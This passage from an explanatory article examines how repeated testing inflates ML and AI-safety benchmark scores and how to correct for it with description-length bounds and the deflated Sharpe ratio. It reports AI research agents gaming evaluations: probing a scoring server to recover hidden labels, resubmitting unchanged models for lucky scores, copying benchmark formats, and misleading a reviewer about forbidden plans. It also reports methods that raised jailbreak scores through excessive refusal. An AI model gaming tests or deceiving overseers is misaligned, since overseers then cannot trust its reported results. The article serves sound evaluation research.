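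The exceptions matter more for safety research. Of the 34 accuracy competitions, five had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had data from only seven people, and the remaining three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

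### Why a short description limits overfitting

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these mild results. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions may amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Developers may also react only to clear improvements in the score, which limits how much they learn about individual test items.

Arora and Zhang offer an explanation based on how briefly one can describe a successful method. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2^b different methods. If the person who reads it knows nothing about the test items, those 2^b methods are the same whatever the items turn out to be. The developer's long adaptive search is then no worse than a search through a fixed list of 2^b variants, and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. With 95% confidence, the error in the method's score is at most

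√( (b · ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n) )

The reader must be able to rebuild the method from the description and the training data. Arora and Zhang imagine this reader as an expert who knew everything about the field on the day the test set was created and has slept ever since, like Rip van Winkle. The description can simply name a technique from before that date, but it must explain later techniques in full, because they may have become popular by doing well on this test.

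They applied a tighter version of the formula to ResNet-152, an image model with an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images. A prediction counted as an error only when the right label was missing from the model's top five guesses. If the sleeping expert already knew about an earlier model, AlexNet, 426 bits were enough to describe ResNet-152, which implied a true error rate of at most 7.39%. Without AlexNet, the description took 729 bits and the limit on the true error rate rose to 8.49%.

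### Rebuilding a method from 32 tokens

AI agents make it possible to try this with a real reader instead of an imaginary one, since a new agent remembers nothing of an earlier agent's work. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave three jobs to separate instances of Claude Opus:

- An explorer tried to build the best model it could for a task. It received a score on a hidden validation set after each attempt and sometimes made several hundred attempts.
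- A compressor read the explorer's records and described the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- A reproducer received the description and the training data, and nothing else. It had no validation scores and no access to the explorer's code, and the researchers told it not to tune its settings.

The researchers used eight datasets. Two were tables of data, one on incomes and one on simulated gene activity. The others covered the sentiment of film reviews, two kinds of image recognition, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Every time the explorer reached a new best score, the researchers saved a checkpoint and had a reproducer try to match that score.

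Reproducers working from 32 tokens succeeded at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, and doubling the length to 64 tokens gave the same totals. One language-modelling strategy involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. It still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8. Explorers that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did about as well as those that saw full scores.

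On six of the datasets, the researchers also ran reproducers with a blank description. These did about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint and never came close to the later ones, so the other reproducers were not relying only on what they already knew about machine learning.

A reproducer succeeded if its validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, for example, the reproducer needed at least 89.3%. So the comparison could miss overfitting of two or three percentage points, which is more than most Kaggle competitions showed. Better evidence comes from a holdout set that no agent saw. The explorers' scores on it closely followed their validation scores on all eight datasets.

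Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorers overfit. They told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them direct access to the validation items. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 items, or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of these checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce therefore detected every case of serious overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

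This is a good result for detecting blatant cheating. But training on the test items is much cruder than gradually adjusting a method in response to its scores, and Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle kind of overuse. A method that had gained three points by gradual fitting would not count as an overfitted checkpoint under their 10% rule or as a failure to reproduce under their 5% rule.

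They also caution that the mathematical guarantee covers the model that the reproducer builds, so a close match is only indirect evidence about the explorer's own model. The guarantee also assumes that the agents had no prior knowledge of the validation data, but a language model may have seen public datasets during training. Bertran and colleagues think any such exposure had little effect, because the explorers needed many attempts to improve and very short descriptions stopped working. They suggest settling the question with data collected after the model's training ended.

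The guarantee is weak at these lengths. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description and 5,000 validation items, it ensures only that the score is within about 20 points of the truth. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to their formula, which treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although compressors choose from a much smaller set of sensible phrases. The reassurance comes mainly from the holdout scores, which the description-length argument plausibly explains.

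### Whether safety evaluations are equally robust

Many safety methods are also short recipes that specify, for example, a type of training data, a learning rate and a number of passes. If a fresh agent can rebuild such a method from a one-sentence description and get a similar result, the method's gain probably does not depend on quirks of individual test items. Of the experiment's eight datasets, the closest to safety research contains chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints on that dataset. But the models in that task only predicted people's preferences, and none of the eight datasets tested whether a model deceives anyone or resists jailbreaks.

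The main reason for doubt is that the safety benchmarks are much smaller. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items for every task in their main experiment, while Chen and colleagues' safety benchmarks had around 200. A 50-bit description guarantees a score to within about 6 points on 5,000 items, but only to within 31 points on 200. With 200 items and 150 random lists, about as many as the attempts those agents made on deception, the voting attack would reach about 69%. Ordinary research should inflate scores far less, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from much larger tests.

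With so few items, even a short description can leak information about them. The answer key to a 200-item yes-or-no test takes only 200 bits, and 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can encode about 530, so a compressor could in principle fit the whole key in its description. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but a phrase such as "add examples about medical role-play" could easily pass on what the explorer had learned about a handful of items.

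The yes-or-no format of many safety evaluations may worsen overfitting. Bertran and colleagues cite a proof by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt that having many classes can reduce the overfitting that test reuse makes possible. ImageNet has a thousand classes, while these evaluations have two outcomes. However, Arora and Zhang are unsure how much the proof explains about ImageNet, because it relies on an unnatural distribution of data.

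Grading by an AI model creates a different problem, because the easiest way to raise the score may be to exploit the grader. Suppose a grader tends to mark any answer that ends with a warning as safe. "Always add a warning" is only a few tokens long, so a reproducer would match the score easily, and the gain would also appear on fresh items if the same grader marked them. "Refuse every request" is just as short and would get a perfect score on a test that measures only resistance to jailbreaks. A short description protects against fitting the items but not against fitting a flawed scoring rule, which shows up as a transfer gap instead.

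Many safety scores are also close to the maximum. If a model passes 190 of 200 items, its score can improve only on the ten it fails. A developer who reads those ten transcripts and writes matching training examples could get the model to pass three of them without making it safer in general. The score would rise by only 1.5 points, but the developer could report closing 30% of the remaining gap.

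Bertran and colleagues' 5% tolerance is much too wide in this range. A reproducer that passed 181 of the 200 items would count as matching the explorer's 190, even though its model failed almost twice as often. To use their method on safety evaluations, researchers would have to compare failure rates instead of pass rates, and would need many more items to measure failure rates precisely.

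## What has been measured in alignment research

Alignment research has nothing like Kaggle's private test sets. The best evidence comes from two 2026 Anthropic studies in which AI agents did the research and left a record of what they tried.

Researchers could separate the parts of the inflation with a second set of items of the same kind, if they scored every attempt on it and showed nobody the results until the end. An attempt that was not influenced by the visible items should do equally well on both sets, on average. If the later attempts as a group do better on the visible items, the search has fitted its methods to those items. If the gap between the two sets is larger for the winner than for the group, the excess is luck in selection. Any gain that holds on the second set but disappears in a different kind of test is lost to the transfer gap. Neither study had such a set, so readers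 have to infer the causes from the size of the gaps and from what the agents did.

### Nine agents and one test set

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels the training data for a larger, stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

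where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes cost nothing.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days and recovered 0.97 of it. The agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked.

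Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, picked the version that scored best and used it to train the next generation of models. Picking the best version is selection inflation, and building on it is adaptive reuse, since each new generation starts from a model that happened to suit those test items. Agents also worked out the hidden labels of the five items they were least sure about by changing the prediction for one item, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

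Limiting submissions eliminated the tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and kept using the same tricks.

Luck probably explains only a small part of the 0.97, although this kind of score magnifies noise. Suppose the teacher is 20 percentage points below the ceiling and the test has 1,000 items. With accuracy near 75%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, or 0.07 on the recovered-gap scale. An attempt that scored three standard errors too high by chance would gain about 0.2. That is nearly as much as the 0.23 the researchers' best method achieved, but much less than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

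Results on other datasets are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the ideas that the agents had developed on chat data to judging maths and coding solutions. They retuned the settings for each dataset but did not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top idea recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still double the human-tuned baseline. The other idea recovered 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on coding.

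Lucky or overfitted chat items cannot explain the maths scores, so both ideas contain a real improvement. The idea that failed on coding seems to have transferred poorly because it relies on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses are much worse for code than for maths.

New test questions would not have exposed every problem. When the agents worked on maths directly, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on test questions drawn from a different distribution. A shortcut that works throughout a family of datasets can therefore look like a real improvement until someone tests the method on data where the shortcut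 is missing.

The half-point gain in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, is harder to interpret. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues' technical account identifies a different method, which had recovered 0.78 on the chat data. This method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preference between each pair of answers. In production those preferences were too weak to correct much, perhaps because Wen and colleagues asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first.

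The trial therefore cannot distinguish a transfer gap from a faulty adaptation, though repeating it with better elicitation would address this. A gain within the noise could also still be real. Scoring the 0.78 method on new chat items would show how much improvement there was to transfer.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

The study by Chen and colleagues four months later had better safeguards. Its agents tried to raise models' scores on some benchmarks, but the study hid one benchmark for each behaviour from them. It also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, so that an agent could not make a model safe by ruining its general abilities.

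Chen and colleagues warn that the score of the best of roughly 150 methods is biased upwards, and the size of this bias can be roughly estimated. If a model starts at 40% on three benchmarks of 200 items each and none of the methods works, the best one would still be expected to close up to 10% of the safety gap by luck. That is a small part of the 82% that the agents closed on deception, but it could be a third of the 26% they closed on sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). Anthropic reports that repeated runs on deception closed 85% on average, so the search reliably finds methods that score this well. But repeating the search does not remove luck or fit that comes from the items, because every run used the same ones.

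The baselines may also inflate the gains a little. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. A model can score badly partly by chance, so unless they measured those scores again after choosing, the baselines may be slightly too low, which would overstate every gain.

Choosing between methods on the hidden benchmark turned it into a validation set, but this can have inflated the best score only slightly, because only the top three methods on the leaderboard were candidates. If the three were equally good, the best score on 200 items would be at most about 3 points too high on average. In the Petri audits, which remained a clean test, the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every behaviour and conversation length.

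These results and the top methods' success on all ten hidden benchmarks show that the improvements are real, but they don't show how much of each score is inflation. The hidden benchmarks deliberately used new domains, scenarios or formats, so a smaller gain on one of them could come from luck, overfitting to the original test items, or incomplete transfer to the new setting.

### What happens with only one benchmark

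An additional experiment shows why the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues let a team optimize for only Open-Prompt-Injection, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same weakness and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

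Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on its team's benchmark in the first team, 24.2% in the second and 79.2% in the third. Chen and colleagues then scored each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had never used. For all three teams, the average change from the untrained model was within 3 percentage points of zero.

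Luck cannot produce gains of 70% or more on benchmarks of this size. The methods may have fit individual test questions, but this is unlikely to be the main cause because the agents saw only scores, never the questions. Most plausibly, the methods taught the model to resist one style of attack and the other benchmarks used different styles, which is called a transfer gap. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by reserving half of each benchmark. If the gain persisted on the reserved half but vanished on the other benchmarks, the cause would have been a transfer gap.

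Some methods raised their scores simply by making the model refuse more. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a separate test for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. More jailbreak prompts of the same kind would not have revealed these excessive refusals.

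### Does the top of the leaderboard mean anything?

For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues also used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores mean safer behaviour.

| Position among methods that passed | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
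| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The mid-ranked method on the leaderboard achieved almost all of the safety gain of the top-ranked one. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better, and the difference between the two was well within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may stop producing general improvement once a method does reasonably well on them. The small models may already be as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or safety may still be improving, but too slowly for four methods per behaviour to show it. Selection inflation could also contribute, because the top methods got there partly through luck and may be closer to the middle than their scores suggest. Rescoring the methods on new items from the original benchmarks would help show whether it does. If the winner's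 lead shrank, it was partly due to luck or to fitting the original items. If the lead stayed the same and the audit scores still didn't improve, the problem would be that gains on the benchmarks don't transfer to the audit.

A model can score higher on benchmarks and still do worse in a safety audit. In one run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winner scored higher on the benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary run, but it was rated less safe in the Petri audit, and only slightly safer than the untrained model.

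Comparisons between whole searches are noisy too. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search without some of the agents' tools, and the best result in each setup closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the gap. The highest figure came from agents with no internet access, which had only a stored literature review. Each setup had a single run, and results vary more between repeated runs of the same setup than they did between these setups, so the ranking is weak evidence of which tools help.

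### Winners that barely pass

Searching for the best method also favors methods that get lucky on tests they only have to pass. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts, so a method could lose up to about 11 points and still pass. All ten reported methods lowered scores on this test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Since agents' methods counted only if they passed, the true losses are probably somewhat larger than measured.

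The same problem arose when twelve agents spent a week training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, to reduce ten unwanted behaviours at once. They were not allowed to make the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. Of 227 scored versions, twelve beat the eventual winner on safety but failed the refusal test. The winner passed it by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. When many versions cluster around a limit, some pass by chance, and the search tends to select them because refusing more also raises the safety score. Testing the winner on another set of harmless requests would show whether it really meets the limit. The agents in this run were optimising Petri's score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

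Deliberate cheating was a smaller problem, as far as the monitor could detect. In most of the 39 confirmed cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by luck. In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, which would have fitted the method to the test. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases belong to more than one group). The researchers could count these cases because they had the agents' full transcripts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of automated research systems, likewise finds that full logs and code reveal selective reporting far better than the finished paper does.

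### Noise in human-led work

People who run safety evaluations by hand face the same noise, usually with fewer records of what they tried. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each training run with five random seeds, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests.

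A developer who tried several seeds and reported the safest model could present that 9-point difference as the effect of a new method. Some of the difference may be real, but it would be specific to that model, and anyone who used the same method with a new seed should expect an average result. Testing the same models on new requests would show which differences between them persist, and training with new seeds would show what the method itself achieves.

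Even a fixed model can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. The overall score may be more accurate than this figure suggests, because some of the errors cancel out. The errors matter more when a developer uses individual failures to decide what to change next.

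Noise varies so much between benchmarks that researchers need to measure it for each one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scored one sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features, five times with different seeds. The standard deviation was at most 0.3% of the average score on some measures, but 16 to 39% on another measure in some settings. Scores in those settings were close to zero, and a comparison based on one seed would mostly reflect noise.

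The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics scored as less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. A gain that appears on only one of two harmfulness benchmarks is a transfer gap, unless it disappears when the model is tested on fresh items from the favourable benchmark. If the developer chose which benchmark to report after seeing both results, the reported gain also reflects selection inflation.

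Scoring rules leave similar room for choice. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 715,312 evaluations of 26 small models and finds that the models' safety rankings shift substantially depending on how ambiguous results are counted. Each reasonable way of counting them gives a developer another chance to show a gain. Recalculating the score under all of them takes almost no extra work, and a gain that appears under only one deserves little trust.

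### Errors by AI judges

Most safety evaluations with free-form answers now use an AI model to judge the answers, and a search can exploit the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several such judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests. An automated judge had already marked all of these responses as harmful, but the human labelers agreed on only 1,437 (about 22%).

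One of the attacks in that study generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. Among 1,000 harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

so the attack would appear to succeed on most requests even if the model never did anything harmful. This is selection inflation within a single item. But the attack would look just as successful on new requests with the same judge, so at the level of the whole evaluation it belongs to the transfer gap. Only a more reliable judge, such as a person, can reveal it.

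This error makes models look less safe than they are. The opposite error would help the developer of a safety method, who might train a model to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge tends to miss.

The study's main finding, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, comes from a difficult selection of responses. The human labellers saw only responses that a judge had already flagged, so the data contain few of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. Accuracy on all responses would be higher. But the difficult cases matter most for an attack or a training method that searches for high scores, because the search will tend to find them.

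### Defences that failed stronger tests

The largest differences between reported and later results come from defences against deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of such failures in image recognition. Researchers proposed many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, but later evaluations showed that most of the improvised ones did not work. The attacks that defeated them often already existed when the defences were published. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark scores and fear that research on language models is repeating the mistake.

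*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences it covers, although the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

A change from nearly zero to more than 90% is far too large to come from luck in choosing among variants. Fitting to the test items may have contributed, because researchers often test defences on a fixed collection of known jailbreak prompts. But the main cause is probably a transfer gap, since the original tests used old attacks and the later ones used attacks adapted to the defence. Testing a defence on new prompts produced by the old attacks would separate these two explanations. If it still blocked them, then it does resist that kind of attack, and its developers overstated how much else it could resist.

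A transfer gap can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour almost eliminated the bad answers on the standard evaluation. But when the experimenters added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, the model again gave a substantial number of bad answers to two of the eight test questions. Adding more standard questions would have made the apparent success look more certain. The experimenters found the remaining problem only because they knew what the model had learned earlier and tested it in a similar context.

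## The deflated Sharpe ratio: subtracting the gain that luck would produce

Developers who record every attempt can correct the best score for the luck involved in choosing it. Finance's best-known tool for this is Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio. An analyst first estimates how well the best strategy would have done if none of the strategies tried had any skill, then tests whether the actual winner did convincingly better.

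### From a list of backtests to one probability

Suppose an analyst has backtested N strategies on the same prices and picked the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The analyst collects all N ratios, including those of the rejected strategies, and calculates their variance, V. Multiplying the square root of V by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws gives a hurdle:

SR₀ = √V · (expected maximum for N attempts)

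The hurdle, given by the false strategy theorem, is the ratio that the best of N independent strategies would show on average if every true ratio were zero and the estimates followed a normal distribution with variance V. For 100 strategies, this expected maximum is 2.53 standard deviations. For a million, it is still only about 4.9, so a very high ratio can be persuasive even when the analyst knows the number of attempts only roughly.

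The last step compares the winner with the hurdle. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting*, give the full formula:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²) )

- SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, so it is a daily ratio if the returns are daily. SR₀ must use the same period.
- T is the number of returns in the backtest.
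- γ₃ is the skewness of the winner's returns. It is zero if they are symmetrical and negative if the extreme returns are mostly losses.
- γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

Skewness and kurtosis matter because some strategies earn a little on most days and occasionally lose a lot. A backtest that happens to contain few of the bad days makes such a strategy look profitable and safe. The formula allows for this by enlarging the standard error. With a fixed threshold in place of SR₀, the formula gives the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* to assess a single strategy.

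A tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), works through a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5, chosen from 100 and backtested on 1,250 trading days. The 100 annual ratios have a variance of 0.5, so the hurdle is 2.53 × √0.5 = 1.79. The strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Its Sharpe ratio is 4.5 standard errors above zero but only 1.28 above the hurdle, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. If the returns had been normally distributed, it would have been 0.94.

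Bailey and colleagues built an online tool that demonstrates the calculation on random prices, which contain no real pattern. It tries every combination of entry day, holding period, direction and stop loss (the loss at which the strategy exits the trade). In one example, the best of about 20,000 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on new ones. A sample report with the same settings gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.37, low enough that an investor who applied the correction would have rejected the strategy.

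### What the probability means

The tutorial's deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90 means that if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio equaled the hurdle, 90% of backtests of that length would show a lower ratio than the one observed. The deflated Sharpe ratio is one minus a p-value, which is how jsharpe (2026), a Python library for these calculations, defines the probabilistic version. The tutorial makes a common mistake by describing the 0.90 as a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive.

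The chance that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skilled strategies are. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list five recurring errors in using Sharpe ratios, one of which is confusing the p-value with the probability that a strategy has no skill. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a guide for coding agents based on their work, gives the example of a hedge fund with 24 months of returns and a p-value of 3.4%. Suppose one fund in ten has skill, and a skilled fund has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Among funds with results at least this good, 36% would have no skill.

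### Pass-or-fail items in place of returns

For a safety evaluation, the paired gain on each item (+1, −1 or 0) takes the place of a daily return. The average of these gains divided by their standard deviation corresponds to the Sharpe ratio per period. Multiplying by the square root of the number of items turns it into z, the gain divided by its standard error. If the spread among the variants is due only to noise, the whole calculation reduces to

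deflated probability = Φ( z − expected maximum for N attempts )

In the earlier example, the best of 100 variants gained 7 points on 400 items, with a standard error of 2.24 points, so its z is 3.13. For a single planned test, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.0009, which most researchers would consider strong evidence. Subtracting the expected maximum of 2.53 leaves a z of only 0.60 and a deflated probability of about 0.73, well short of a 0.95 standard. To reach 0.95, the best variant would have needed a gain of 9.3 points.

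The corrections for the number of attempts and for sample length apply directly, with items replacing trading days. The terms for skewness and kurtosis hardly matter for pass-or-fail items. No item can count for less than −1, so a single item can't produce an extreme loss, and the gain and the disagreement rate together determine the distribution of item results. In the example, including both terms would change the standard error by less than 2%. A developer using graded scores, such as Petri's scale from 1 to 10, can calculate the standard error directly from the item-by-item differences.

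Correlation between test items is a bigger concern. In finance, one month's return may be correlated with the next month's, and the 2026 version of the formula accounts for this. When the true ratio is zero, a correlation of 0.2 between successive months raises the variance of the estimate by half. Test items have no meaningful order, but those that share a passage or a scenario template are also correlated. If this tripled the standard error, as in Miller's reading-comprehension example, the z of 3.13 would fall to 1.04, which would not be convincing evidence of a gain even if the developer had made only one attempt.

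### How many items a search needs

Minimum backtest length turns the same reasoning into a planning rule. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe it as a way to avoid selecting a strategy that has a high Sharpe ratio in the backtest and a ratio of zero or less on new data. The analyst chooses the highest ratio that luck may produce on average and solves for the length of the price history:

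years = (expected maximum for N attempts / highest acceptable annual ratio)²

For 45 configurations, the expected maximum is 2.24, so keeping the Sharpe ratio expected from luck down to 1 takes 2.24² ≈ 5 years of prices. This is why the limit for five years of prices is 45 configurations.

For a safety evaluation, the equivalent is

items = disagreement rate × (expected maximum for N attempts / highest acceptable gain)²

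With 100 attempts, a 20% disagreement rate and an acceptable gain of 3 points, the number of items needed is 0.2 × (2.53 / 0.03)², or about 1,420. The table gives the number for other searches at the same disagreement rate.

| Independent variants, none with any effect | Expected best gain of 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 550 | 1,240 |
| 100 | 510 | 1,420 | 3,200 |
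| 1,000 | 850 | 2,350 | 5,300 |

On a benchmark with 200 items, a developer who wanted to keep the expected gain from luck below 3 points could test only three independent variants. The number of items is usually harder to change than the number of attempts, so the formula is most useful for deciding how many variants to test or what size of improvement to take seriously.

A developer who meets the minimum can still get a lucky result. The hurdle is an average, so the best of 100 useless variants will exceed it in about 44% of searches. Meeting the minimum also doesn't ensure that a search can confirm a real improvement. With 100 variants, a measured gain of 7 points reaches a deflated probability of 0.95 only if the evaluation has about 710 items.

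### When the variants really differ

The calculation for the 7-point gain assumed that the variants' measured gains differed only because of noise. Bailey and López de Prado's method uses the observed spread instead, which also includes any true differences between attempts. If some variants work and others do harm, the spread is wider and the hurdle is higher, so the best variant needs a larger gain to pass.

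Suppose, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, that the true gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Noise brings the standard deviation of the measured gains to 3 points, so the hurdle rises from 5.7 points to 2.53 × 3 = 7.6. The 7-point gain now falls below the hurdle, and its deflated probability drops from 0.73 to 0.40. Yet under the same assumptions, the winner's expected true gain after shrinkage is 3.1 points, with about a 98% chance that the true gain is above zero. These results are compatible because the low deflated probability means only that a 7-point best score is unremarkable for 100 variants with that much spread, and the winning variant may still work.

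The same choice determines the result of the tutorial's example. Over 1,250 trading days, noise alone would give the annual Sharpe ratios of useless strategies a variance of about 0.2. The example's variance is 0.5, so more than half of it may reflect true differences between strategies. Using 0.2 would lower the hurdle from 1.79 to 1.14 and raise the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.90 to 0.99, which would pass a 0.95 standard.

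Safety researchers can calculate the noise from the disagreement rate and the number of items instead of relying on the observed spread across variants. The calculated noise alone is better for testing whether luck among useless variants could explain the result. An observed spread much wider than this noise is evidence that the variants differ, and shrinkage then gives a more useful estimate of what the winner achieves.

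The observed spread is also easy to manipulate. A developer could add 900 copies of the unmodified model to the list of attempts, each with a gain of zero. The expected maximum would rise from 2.53 to 3.26 standard deviations, but the standard deviation of the gains would fall to less than a third of what it was, so the hurdle would drop from 5.7 points to 2.3. The deflated probability of the 7-point gain would rise to 0.98. To prevent this, the analyst has to count nearly identical attempts as one, and deciding which attempts qualify is a separate problem.

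### Scores close to the maximum

The normal approximation breaks down when a model already passes almost every item. Suppose the unmodified model passes 392 of 400. A variant that passes all 400 fixes eight failures and introduces none, so its z is only √8 = 2.83. If it were the best of 100 variants, its deflated probability would be 0.62. For a perfect variant to reach 0.95, the unmodified model would have to fail at least 18 items.

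The normal approximation also understates the probability of getting this result by luck. If a variant has no true effect, each of the eight disagreements is equally likely to go either way, so the chance that all eight favour the variant is 1 in 256, or 0.39%, compared with 0.23% under the approximation. The exact calculation is simple, and it is safer when a variant and the baseline disagree on only a few items. However, a developer in this position still needs harder items, or many more items, to get the evidence that the test lacks.

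### The 2026 revision

Another flaw in the original method is that, after subtracting the average best result of N useless strategies, it divides by the standard error of a single strategy. The best of 100 results varies much less from search to search than a single result does, with a standard deviation of 0.43 standard errors. This makes the method much stricter than it appears. If 100 independent strategies are useless and their results differ only because of noise, the best will pass a 0.95 threshold in about 0.15% of searches, rather than the 5% that the threshold implies.

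López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd changed this step, and according to skills.sh their formula divides by the standard deviation of the maximum. For the 7-point gain, z becomes 0.60 / 0.43 = 1.40, and the deflated probability rises from 0.73 to about 0.92. This agrees with a direct calculation, in which the chance that none of 100 useless, independent variants would gain 7 points is also about 92%.

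The gain still narrowly misses the 0.95 standard. To meet it, the best variant would now need a gain of 7.2 points instead of 9.3, or the evaluation would need about 430 items instead of 710. Useless searches would pass about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. People who report a deflated Sharpe ratio should therefore say which version they used.

The jsharpe software can add to the confusion because two of its functions adjust the variance in opposite directions. One multiplies it by the variance of the maximum of N standard normal draws, which shrinks as N grows. The other multiplies it by 1 + ln N, on the grounds that choosing from a larger pool makes the result more uncertain. For the 7-point gain, the first gives 0.92 and the second 0.60. The first is correct for independent variants with equal noise.

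The revision also gives a standard error for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time. For the hedge fund with 24 months of returns, this standard error is 0.379, compared with 0.214 under the usual assumptions. A follow-up paper, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026), covers markets in which turbulent days tend to follow one another. Neither refinement is much use for an evaluation made of separate pass-or-fail items.

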